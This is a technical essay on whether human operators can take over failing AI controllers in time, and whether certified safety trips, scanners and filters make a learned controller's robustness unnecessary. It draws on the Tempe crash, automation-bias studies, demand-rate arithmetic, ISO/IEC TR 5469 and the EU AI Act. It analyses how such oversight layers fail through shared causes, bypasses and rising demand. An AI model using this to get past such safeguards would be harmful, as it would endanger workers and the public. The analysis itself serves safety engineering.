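A takeover succeeds only if the person notices the failure, understands it, has enough time to act, knows how to run the equipment by hand and has manual controls that work. On the vessel, an operator might have to notice that the pressure is rising, work out whether the controller, a transmitter or a blocked outlet is to blame, and cut the feed before the pressure reaches the trip's threshold. The operator can't cut the feed if manual commands to the inlet valve pass through the computer that has failed.

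If each of the five conditions independently holds 95 per cent of the time, all five hold together 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵), and the takeover fails in the other 23 per cent. Even SIL 1 allows a safety function to fail on at most 10 per cent of demands. In practice the conditions are linked, since an operator who understands the plant well is also more likely to notice trouble and know how to correct it.

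### How long people take

The most thorough measurements come from cars that drive themselves until they meet a situation they cannot handle, then prompt the driver to take control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles. They define takeover time as the time from the car's prompt to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Many of their figures come from a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2019). *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) reports that this meta-analysis drew on 129 studies. The average time in each experimental condition ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, the average was shorter, at 1.14 seconds, perhaps because those drivers were watching the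 road more closely than volunteers in a simulator.

An average is a poor basis for a plan, because some people take much longer. In one experiment in the review, young drivers in medium traffic took 3.32 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.44. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common shape for data with a long upper tail, 42 per cent needed longer than the average, 5 per cent needed more than 6 seconds and 1 per cent more than 8. More time helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues report that takeovers go worse when the request comes much too early, and drivers may mistake it for a false alarm.

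A supervisor with a stop button would often have too little time to stop the forklift. A forklift moving at 2 metres per second needs 1 metre to brake, so if the network misses a person 3 metres ahead, the supervisor has 2 metres, or 1 second, to react. That is less than even the manufacturers' average. The supervisor also gets no request to act, because the network does not detect that it has missed anyone. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* describes experiments on such failures in cars and ranks them by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing.

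Engineers can rank a plant's failures in the same way. Without cooling, the vessel described earlier would become dangerous within 20 minutes, or within 2 minutes if the reaction gave off ten times as much heat. There is less evidence on how long control-room staff need to respond. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) notes that operators who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before they take over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator coming from another task could start a standby pump at once, but might not understand the fault within 20 minutes.

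### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote about conventional automation in process plants and aircraft, but her argument applies equally to learned controllers. It runs as follows.

1. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, mainly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. A practised operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments. One who has only watched it for months may overcorrect and make it swing up and down.
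3. Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build.
4. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual.
5. Nobody can stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Alarms must therefore do the watching, and someone still has to notice if the alarms fail.
6. If the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether they look acceptable.

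She concludes that the human monitor has "an impossible task". The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

Good automation can even hide a fault. Suppose the vessel's outlet slowly blocks. The controller keeps the pressure normal by reducing the feed, and the operator sees nothing wrong until the feed cannot go any lower. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor for unusual adjustments like these and make their failures obvious.

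Her argument fits the vessel better than the forklift. A supervisor can easily check the network's decision on a forklift, because they can see at once whether someone is standing in front of it. The hard part is looking in the right direction in the second when it matters.

### Skill loss and overreliance

CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Few studies have measured this in industry, and some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, but in only 22.4 per cent of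 those they performed without it afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

Overreliance is easier to test, because researchers can give people wrong advice on purpose. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. A real product should be wrong less often,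 but people may then check its suggestions less.

Wrong advice did less damage in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people interpreting X-rays. Correct AI feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. On these figures, the feedback improves average accuracy if it is right in more than 26 per cent of cases (4.8/(13.4 + 4.8)). Students gained 13.0 points from correct feedback and lost 9.6 from wrong feedback, so for them it would have to be right in more than 42 per cent of cases. A plant cannot rely on such averages, because the few cases where the advice is wrong may be the dangerous ones.

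Other results suggest that automation bias is less general. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with nothing at stake, and the evidence was much weaker for experts doing their usual work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets and members of the public were more likely to discount correct AI advice than to accept incorrect advice. The experiment did not test whether people overlook problems that the AI fails to mention, which is the greater concern when someone supervises a controller.

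The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort, so an approval screen should make rejecting an action as easy as accepting it.

Warning people that an AI can be wrong only partly protects them from its errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people received wrong AI advice on one type of image. Those who had been warned about AI errors misclassified 32 per cent of these images, those who had not been warned misclassified 35 per cent, and people working without AI misclassified 4 per cent. The warning helped more in a later phase, when warned people got 15 per cent wrong and unwarned people got 24 per cent wrong.

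### Alarms and AI advice in a control room

The closest evidence for the vessel comes from *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), in which 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant during three faults. One group had a basic alarm system, a second had alarms sorted by priority, and a third also had procedures on screen. The fourth group had all of this plus an AI system that detected the fault early, explained its likely consequences and listed the steps to take.

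AI advice made people react and recover faster in the two simpler faults. In the hardest fault, where they had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms, the advice led them to acknowledge more alarms but did not significantly reduce errors. Sorting the alarms by priority did reduce errors in the hardest fault, though not in the simpler ones. This result is tentative, because the researchers made 31 comparisons between those two groups, and one or two would look significant by chance. The participants also expected something to go wrong, so the experiment could not show how they would respond after months of quiet shifts.

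*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in the nuclear field with 32 graduate students. A system that helped them identify the right procedure for abnormal conditions cut both their errors and their decision time by 25 per cent.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the automated driving system. The NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash.

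| Seconds before impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could see her |
| 1.2 | The system recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back from emergency braking for one second, without an alarm |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
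| 0.2 | An alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at about 63 kilometres an hour |

The system kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The design relied on the operator to notice an emergency for herself.

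The operator was streaming a television show and had looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and respond. About 19 minutes earlier, the system had sounded an alert as it disengaged, and the operator had taken control 3 seconds later. Full braking required about 21 metres, a distance the car covered in just over a second at its original speed. If she had again taken 3 seconds to respond, the car could have stopped in time only if the alarm had sounded more than 4 seconds before impact.

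The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of the risk as a contributing factor. About five months before the crash, the company had stopped using a second operator in each car. It had also switched off the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, to avoid possible radar interference. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

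An attentive operator would probably have prevented this death. The crash is therefore strong evidence against relying on attention that nobody checks, though it does not prove that human supervision cannot work. Uber later restored the second operator and the manufacturer's braking. It also installed a camera system that chimes when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

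### What people add, and how to keep them ready

People can deal with failures that nobody designed for. In 1989, an engine failure on United Airlines Flight 232 destroyed all the hydraulics that moved the aircraft's control surfaces. The crew had no procedure for this, but they worked out how to steer with the remaining engines and reached an airport, where 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. In a plant, an operator might hear a pump rattling when no sensor measures noise. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI outputs against their own senses and independent instruments.

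The pilots had about 44 minutes. Bainbridge, too, says that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and she divides the work accordingly. If shutting down is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, and if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. People can handle failures that leave several minutes to think. For failures in between, a well-rehearsed first action can give them more time. On the vessel, the conventional controller could take over at once while the operator looked for the cause.

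To keep operators' skills fresh, Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. She does not measure how much this helps. Manual control may reduce output somewhat, but operators may welcome it. At one plant she knew, operators switched the process to manual at night when no managers were present. She also advises teaching general strategies for diagnosing problems, since no simulator can include a fault that nobody has imagined.

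A site can test its own takeovers by running unannounced drills and timing each one from the fault to a safe state. By the same arithmetic as for clean trials, the site would need 29 successes in a row to claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one takeover in ten fails. At one drill a month, that takes nearly two and a half years, and the result applies only to the shifts, staff and faults that the drills covered.

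## Whether an independent safety layer makes the model's robustness unnecessary

People often can't take over in time, and a learned model is hard to test to the standard that safety requires. Many engineers therefore rely on conventional devices like the vessel's trip. They let the AI system optimise the process and keep the hard limits in certified equipment that contains no AI. If that equipment works whatever the AI system does, knowing how robust the AI system is may seem unnecessary.

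### The containment argument

Foster (2026), in *The Overlooked Industrial AI Race*, writes that AI in industrial equipment should be "in the loop, not in charge". It may propose improvements and predict faults, but the interlocks (devices that block or stop dangerous actions) belong in conventional layers certified to industrial standards. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, also bases the safety argument on a rule-based check outside the AI model. CISA and its partner agencies advise that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions for operational technology. Foster still wants the model itself rigorously tested, and he does not go as far as concluding that its errors cannot cause harm.

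For the vessel, the argument runs as follows.

1. The vessel can burst only if its pressure rises too high.
2. The trip shuts the feed before that happens, whatever the controller does.
3. The vessel therefore bursts only if the trip has failed, and engineers know roughly how often trips fail.
4. So the controller's error rate drops out of the calculation.

The last step of the argument draws support from King's observation, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, that accidents cannot happen more often than the protection fails. If the trip fails once a century, the vessel cannot burst more than once a century on average, even under a controller that drives the pressure up every hour. King's method for functions with frequent demands therefore ignores the demand rate. On this reasoning, engineers can assess the transmitter, logic and valve instead of the neural network, which is easier.

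Many learned controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), plants typically need their limits met at every step, which the standard methods do not guarantee. A supervisor, which researchers often call a safety filter, can provide that guarantee, and it need not reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained with a filter in place, even without information about the filter, can eventually do as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind.

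A safety layer makes the model's robustness unnecessary only if simple limits capture the hazards, a safe state is reachable, the AI system doesn't overload the layer, the layer is independent of the AI system, and nobody bypasses it.

### Hazards that a simple limit misses

A trip protects only against hazards that show up in the reading it monitors. Suppose the vessel's contents react slowly when cool. A controller that keeps feeding them builds up unreacted material while the temperature and pressure look normal. If the contents then warm up, the material may all react within minutes. The trip shuts the feed, but the vessel already holds everything the reaction needs, so the trip can't bring it to a safe state. Engineers could add a limit on unreacted material, but they would probably have to calculate the amount from past feeds and temperatures, and the calculation could be wrong.

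A trip also needs time to act. Suppose it responds at 10 bar, the vessel can withstand 12, and the valve takes 15 seconds to close. The trip can handle a pressure rise of up to 8 bar a minute. At 10 bar a minute, the pressure would reach 12.5 bar before the valve closed. The designers presumably chose the threshold for the fastest rise they expected from the old controller. A learned controller might cause a faster one by opening the inlet fully on an unusual feedstock. A mechanical stop that limits how far the inlet valve opens would prevent this particular problem.

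More elaborate checks can predict the effects of a change before allowing it. In Rosenthal's experiment, a language model proposed new purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Before each change, a program copied the simulated column, ran the copy 30 minutes forward and tested nine constraints. If the proposal would break any of them, the program kept the last target it had accepted. In one set of runs, the check cut the worst accumulated control error from 11.46 to 0.774.

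However, when the model sometimes abandoned the product specification, the check only limited how far the column strayed from it and did not bring the column back. This fault occurred in six of ten runs, and adding one line to the model's prompt eliminated it in all ten. The check also judged each proposal separately, so it caught only the later steps of gradual failures. It would probably do worse in a real plant, since nobody can simulate one exactly.

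### More demands on the same trip

Operating close to a limit often improves the result an optimiser is set to maximise. Suppose the vessel yields more product at higher pressure, the trip acts at 10 bar, and the pressure varies around its target with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar. If the variation follows a normal distribution, raising the target from 9.5 to 9.7 bar increases the share of readings above the threshold from about one in 3.5 million to about one in 740.

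Rosenthal found a similar problem in the distillation column. Of 590 interventions by the check, 534 arose because the operating specification lay exactly on a safety limit, so even a well-behaved controller kept reaching it. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), a software layer corrected about two fifths of a simulated drone controller's proposals, even after training on the full dataset. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) warns that frequent corrections can carry a system far from its intended behaviour. Still, a software correction is less disruptive than a trip, which stops the plant and has some chance of failing each time it is needed.

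To see how much this matters, suppose the vessel's trip develops a hidden dangerous fault 0.01 times a year. Technicians test it once a year and repair any fault they find. An accident happens if a fault develops and a demand arrives before the next test. If a share *u* of the year remains when the fault develops, and demands arrive at random *d* times a year, the chance of at least one demand in that time is 1 − e^(−du). Averaging over all values of *u* from 0 to 1 gives

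accidents per year ≈ 0.01 × [1 − (1 − e^(−d))/d]

The last column of the table shows the usual shortcut, which multiplies the number of demands by the average probability that the trip is out of order.

| Demands a year | Accidents a year | Demands × failure probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.00048 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.0037 | 0.005 |
| 12 | 0.0092 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.5 |

If the old controller caused a demand on the safety trip every ten years and the learned one causes a demand every month, accidents become about 19 times as frequent with the same trip, rising from about one in 2,070 years to one in 109. An owner who accepts one accident in 1,000 years should no longer be satisfied.

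The shortcut works at 0.1 demands a year, but at 12 it gives an accident rate that is far too high. By the same arithmetic as for the standby controller, the trip is out of order about 0.5 per cent of the time. Multiplying 0.005 by 12 gives 0.06 accidents a year, or six a century, even though the trip breaks only once a century. The shortcut counts all six demands that would arrive during the half-year that an average fault lasts, but the first one causes an accident, and the plant then stops until someone repairs the trip. When demands are rare, a second one during the same fault is so unlikely that the error hardly matters.

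This is also why the low-demand safety integrity level (SIL) no longer applies. A failure probability of 0.005 put the trip in SIL 2. On the hourly scale for high-demand mode, 0.01 failures a year is about 1.1 per million hours, so changing the controller has lowered the trip to SIL 1.

No physical change occurs at one demand a year, the boundary between low and high demand, and *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* (Hokstad, 2014) calls the distinction somewhat arbitrary. *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency* (Zimmermann and Hildebrandt, 2024) derives a single formula for low, medium and high demand. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, permits either measure above the boundary. But *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) notes that a SIL 2 function in high-demand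 mode must be able to tolerate one hardware fault. A trip with a single transmitter and a single valve would not meet this requirement.

Using the wrong measure can also waste money. King describes a drum that collects gas on its way to a flare. The project team had expected few demands on the drum's high-pressure protection, but the operators estimated 22 a year. The low-demand calculation gave a requirement of SIL 2, but SIL 1 was enough to meet the target.

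More frequent testing would be impractical for the vessel. The chance that a demand arrives before the next test depends on the number of demands multiplied by the test interval, so with 12 demands a year, technicians would have to test the trip every three days to restore the old accident rate. Lundteigen and colleagues calculate similarly unrealistic schedules for a flare system and add that so many tests would wear out the devices. Each successful response to a demand also shows that the equipment works, but if a demand reveals a fault and there is no other protection, an accident occurs.

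Nobody can measure the true demand rate before the plant runs. *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, from the functional safety consultancy exida, calculates that if demands are more frequent than the designers assumed, accidents can exceed the tolerable rate by nearly ten times, even though the protection meets its nominal design criteria.

The technical report from the Bureau of Indian Standards separates AI that affects a safety function indirectly, for example by changing the demand rate, from AI that is segregated well enough to have no effect on it. The vessel's controller can change the demand rate, so by this example it belongs in the first group, although the containment argument treats it as fully segregated.

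### One cause that defeats both

The limit of one accident a century holds only if the cause of the high pressure doesn't also disable the trip. Suppose 1 per cent of demands come from a sensor fault or an attack that also stops the trip from detecting the pressure. Each of those demands causes an accident, even if a technician has just tested the trip.

Old demand rate: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 extra accidents a year

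New demand rate: 0.01 × 12 = 0.12 extra accidents a year

At the old rate, this roughly triples the total, to about 0.0015 accidents a year. At the new rate, the total is about 0.13, or one accident every eight years. The shared cause accounts for 93 per cent of these accidents, so halving the trip's own failure rate would barely reduce the total.

The second figure is right only if the share stays at 1 per cent as demands increase, and it may not. If the learned controller causes the extra demands by misjudging accurate readings, the cause doesn't affect the trip's transmitter, and shared-cause accidents would stay near 0.001 a year. If a new feedstock clogs the pipes to both transmitters, or an intruder is interfering with the system, the share could stay the same or rise. Engineers therefore need to know why the controller is causing demands as well as how often.

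The vessel's trip has its own transmitter, logic and valve, but that does not make it fully independent. Both transmitters may connect to the vessel through one narrow pipe, which can freeze, and one technician may calibrate both against the same faulty gauge. *Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?* (Thermos, 2026) adds that manipulated sensor values or corrupted plant records can cause harm even if nobody has broken into a controller.

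Attackers can also target the safety layer itself, even if it is certified. In a 2017 attack that did not involve AI, intruders put malware, later named Triton, on the safety system controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The safety system shut the plant down, which led investigators to the malware.

### Bypassed protection

Operators sometimes bypass a trip to test it, start up the plant or stop false alarms. They have another reason to do so if the trip halts production every month. Suppose they bypass the vessel's trip for one day a year while the plant keeps running and nobody watches the pressure. If demands are as likely that day as on any other, the bypass adds 0.1/365, or 0.00027, accidents a year at the old rate of 0.1 demands a year. At the new rate of 12 demands a year, it adds 12/365, or 0.033, which is more than three times as many as the trip's own faults cause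 in a year.

The cap also disappears if the plant keeps running while the trip is being repaired. *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* (Tveit, 2015) simulated a protective system that failed once a year on average and took about two days to repair. With 10 demands a year, shutting the plant down during repairs made little difference. With 1,000 demands a year, the plant had about 0.99 accidents a year if it shut down during repairs and 6.0 if it kept running.

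Someone can also disable a protection without meaning to. In December 2005, a level gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London. An independent switch should have stopped the flow when the tank was full. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the supplier had not made this clear and nobody had fitted one, so the switch did not work. The petrol overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The gauge had stuck 14 times in the previous three and a half months, and staff had become used to it failing.

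### When the AI is the protection

The containment argument does not apply to the forklift camera, because the network itself performs the safety function. Each person who walks into the truck's path places a demand on that function, and the network's robustness determines how often it responds correctly.

The owner could add a laser scanner that stops the truck if anything enters a fixed zone ahead. This replaces the rule "brake for a person" with a simple distance limit. If the camera misses one person in 1,000 and the scanner independently misses one in 100,000, both miss only one in 100 million. But if thick dust also makes both sensors miss one person in a million, both miss about one in 990,000, nearly all because of the dust. A scanner that treats a blocked view as a fault and stops the truck would prevent most of these misses.

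The scanner will also stop the truck for pallets and loose plastic film. Warehouse managers may then be tempted to let the camera cancel a stop when the network classifies the obstacle as harmless. The scanner would then no longer protect people independently of the network, and a classification error could again cause the truck to hit someone.

### How far the argument can be repaired

An owner can buy protection strong enough for a very bad controller. If one accident in 1,000 years is acceptable, a trip that fails dangerously no more than 0.001 times a year is sufficient at any demand rate, as long as the other premises hold. That rate is about 0.11 dangerous failures per million hours, near the strict end of SIL 2, and achieving it would probably require duplicate transmitters and valves. The controller's robustness would then be unnecessary for safety against that one hazard, though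 a plant that kept shutting down would still be a poor investment.

Using different types of sensor reduces shared causes of failure. A second trip that responds to temperature would still work if the pipe to the pressure transmitters froze, provided that the dangerous conditions also raise the temperature. If this cut the share of demands that defeat the protection from 1 to 0.1 per cent, 12 demands a year would lead to 0.012 shared-cause accidents a year instead of 0.12. That is still more than the trip's own faults cause, so the owner would also need to reduce the number of demands.

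One-way data flow makes it harder for an attacker to reach the protection. CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the operational network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. The vessel's trip could send its readings to the learned controller through a link that physically cannot carry anything back. But the controller still has to send commands to the inlet valve, so an attacker who takes it over can still create demands on the trip. A one-way link also doesn't prevent failures caused by a frozen pipe.

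Owners can limit the demand rate directly by having the supervisor described earlier trim the feed well before the trip has to act. Developers can also train a controller with its safety filter active so that it learns to avoid unnecessary overrides, as *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) does for robots. This training isn't enough by itself if the controller gets the same reward whether or not the filter corrects it.

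The owner should also set a limit on the number of trips and decide beforehand what happens if the plant exceeds it. If demands come once in ten years on average, the chance of two or more in one year is only about 0.5 per cent, so two trips in the first year would be good reason to return to the conventional controller and investigate. exida recommends that designers never assume fewer than one demand in ten years, because they could not verify a lower rate from operating records.

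With these measures in place, the controller still has to be robust, but far less so than the forklift camera. With the original trip and no shared causes or bypasses, one demand every five years leads to about 0.00094 accidents a year, just within the owner's limit. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that demands are no more frequent than that takes about 15 years without a demand on one vessel, or 18 months on ten identical vessels, by the earlier arithmetic for clean records.

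## What counts as adequate for critical equipment

The vessel's owner accepts one accident in 1,000 years, and all the calculations about its trip start from that limit. A safety assessor, a regulator or someone living beside the plant might judge the same equipment by quite different criteria.

### Four meanings of "adequate"

People may call equipment adequate because its remaining risk is tolerable, because it conforms to a standard, because it complies with the law, or because its makers and owners followed accepted good practice. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards republished, defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current state of the art. Assessors establish conformity by comparing a system and its documents with the standard's clauses. The law binds whoever sells or uses the equipment. Good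 practice is what competent engineers in the field normally do, and public agencies often describe it in voluntary guidance.

A system can be adequate in one of these senses and inadequate in another.

| System | Adequate | Inadequate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A certified trip on the vessel, whose learned controller now causes a demand every month | Standard: every part of the trip still has a valid certificate | Tolerable risk: one accident in about 109 years, when the owner accepts one in 1,000 |
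| A forklift camera that misses one person in 1,000, in a locked warehouse that one person crosses each month | Tolerable risk: one miss in about 83 years | Standard: IEC 61508 does not permit AI in safety functions, as Lundteigen reads it |
| An AI safety monitor for a private waterworks, first sold in November 2027 without any attack testing | Law: the EU's attack-resistance duty starts a month later and exempts models already on sale | Good practice: government agencies advise regular attack testing |
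| A forklift camera with a year of site tests and a proven fallback, but without the documents EU law requires | Good practice | Law |

The mismatch on the vessel is the easiest to overlook, because nobody has altered the trip and its certificates are genuine.

### How much risk is tolerable

The technical report's list of abbreviations includes ALARP, MEM and GAMAB, three rules for deciding how much risk to accept. They come from Britain, Germany and France respectively, and they can lead to different decisions about the same truck.

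In Britain, employers must reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under HSE's guidance, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for nearly all workers, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the employer must keep adding protection until the next measure would cost grossly more than the risk reduction it brings is worth.

Suppose the forklift runs 2,000 hours a year and people cross its path twenty times an hour. A network that misses one person in 1,000 will miss 40 a year. Most of those people step aside, so assume that one miss in 5,000 is fatal.

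Deaths per year: 40 / 5,000 = 0.008

Risk to each of 20 workers: 0.008 / 20 = 0.0004 a year, or 1 in 2,500

This is below the upper limit, but the owner still has to consider further protection. Over ten years, the expected number of deaths is 0.08. British government appraisals value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so removing the whole risk would be worth about £160,000. A laser scanner that cost £10,000 and removed most of the risk would clearly be worth fitting, and the owner could not call the truck's risk tolerable without one.

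The German rule, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), starts from the lowest death rate of any age group, about 1 in 5,000 a year among older children. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year, to anyone's risk of death. The forklift's risk is 40 times that limit.

GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "overall at least as good") requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Whether the forklift passes depends on how often the warehouse's drivers used to hit people, which the owner may never have recorded.

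All three rules require an estimate of how often harm will occur, and nobody can reliably estimate that for deliberate attacks. The owner can instead test the system against a stated threat model, then ask whether the harm would be tolerable if a stronger attacker succeeded.

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469 also contains a grid for deciding what kind of evidence an AI system needs. One axis is the usage level, which depends on where the AI is and what it can affect. The examples below are illustrative, apart from the changed demand rate at level C.

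| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | The forklift camera that triggers the brake |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, where it cannot make decisions automatically | A program that warns technicians about a dirty lens |
| B1 | A development tool only, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A language model that drafts the trip's logic |
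| B2 | A development tool only, with no automated decision-making | A program that suggests faults for engineers to consider |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The vessel's controller, which can change the demand rate |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model that forecasts pump repairs from exported data |

The other axis gives the technology class. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover only part of what safety requires, but engineers can identify extra design and testing methods for the rest. In Class III, no known methods cover the rest. One product can have components in different classes. The code libraries that run the forklift's network may be in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

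Engineers apply the existing standards' approach to risk reduction for Class I at every level and for all classes at level D. For Class II at levels A1 to C, they have to draw up a suitable set of additional requirements. For Class III at those levels, the technical report offers no solution, because nobody knew of adequate methods when it came out in 2024.

The forklift camera is at level A1, so whether it can be used depends on whether the network belongs in Class II or Class III. To argue for Class II, the developer would have to list the properties required for safety, such as detecting crouching people in every permitted light level, and name a credible method of verifying each one. A narrow operational design domain and a low speed limit would help. The developer can't reach Class II just by testing the network on more images if nobody has established what those images need to cover.

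The vessel's controller is at level C. A simple formula could be in Class I, but a deep network would again be in Class II or III. The grid also allows learning in service at level D only, so this controller must not adjust its own parameters while it runs. Engineers can retrain it offline, but they must then assess the new version.

The grid is too strict at level C if taken literally. If the owner fits a certified laser scanner as the truck's safety function and keeps the camera as an extra, the camera moves from A1 to C, because the truck no longer depends on it for an acceptable level of risk. If the network is in Class III, the grid still offers no acceptable set of methods, although a camera that can only add braking is much less dangerous than one that is the sole protection. The technical report presents the grid as an example of a classification scheme, so an assessor can use judgement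 here.

The grid also contains no reliability figures. Depending on the risk, a Class II system might need 300 failure-free trials or 60 million. The technical report sets no requirements, so no one can certify a product to it.

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can set requirements but ranks below a full international standard. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. Comments on the committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed the whole series as under development in July.

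### The duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 15 sets duties for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk:

- Robustness: the system must achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life. It must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings.
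- Fail-safe plans: a provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Because the word is "may", Article 15 does not require every high-risk system to have a fallback.
- Attack resistance: the system must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

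The article gives no failure rate, patch size or number of tests. Providers have to work out what "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" mean for a given product, with help from technical standards.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed which equipment these duties cover and when they start.

| Equipment | Rules | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
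| Machinery in general, including forklifts | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | AI Act, including Article 15 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI safety components of pressure equipment, lifts and several other kinds of product | AI Act, including Article 15 | 2 August 2028 |
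| High-risk AI safety components of machinery | New requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of an AI system before the relevant date in the AI Act can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the Act's duties until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, which run many waterworks, providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A supplier that retrains its neural network every month will have to decide whether retraining counts as a significant change. Treating it as routine maintenance would keep the exemption, but the retrained network might miss people whom the original detected.

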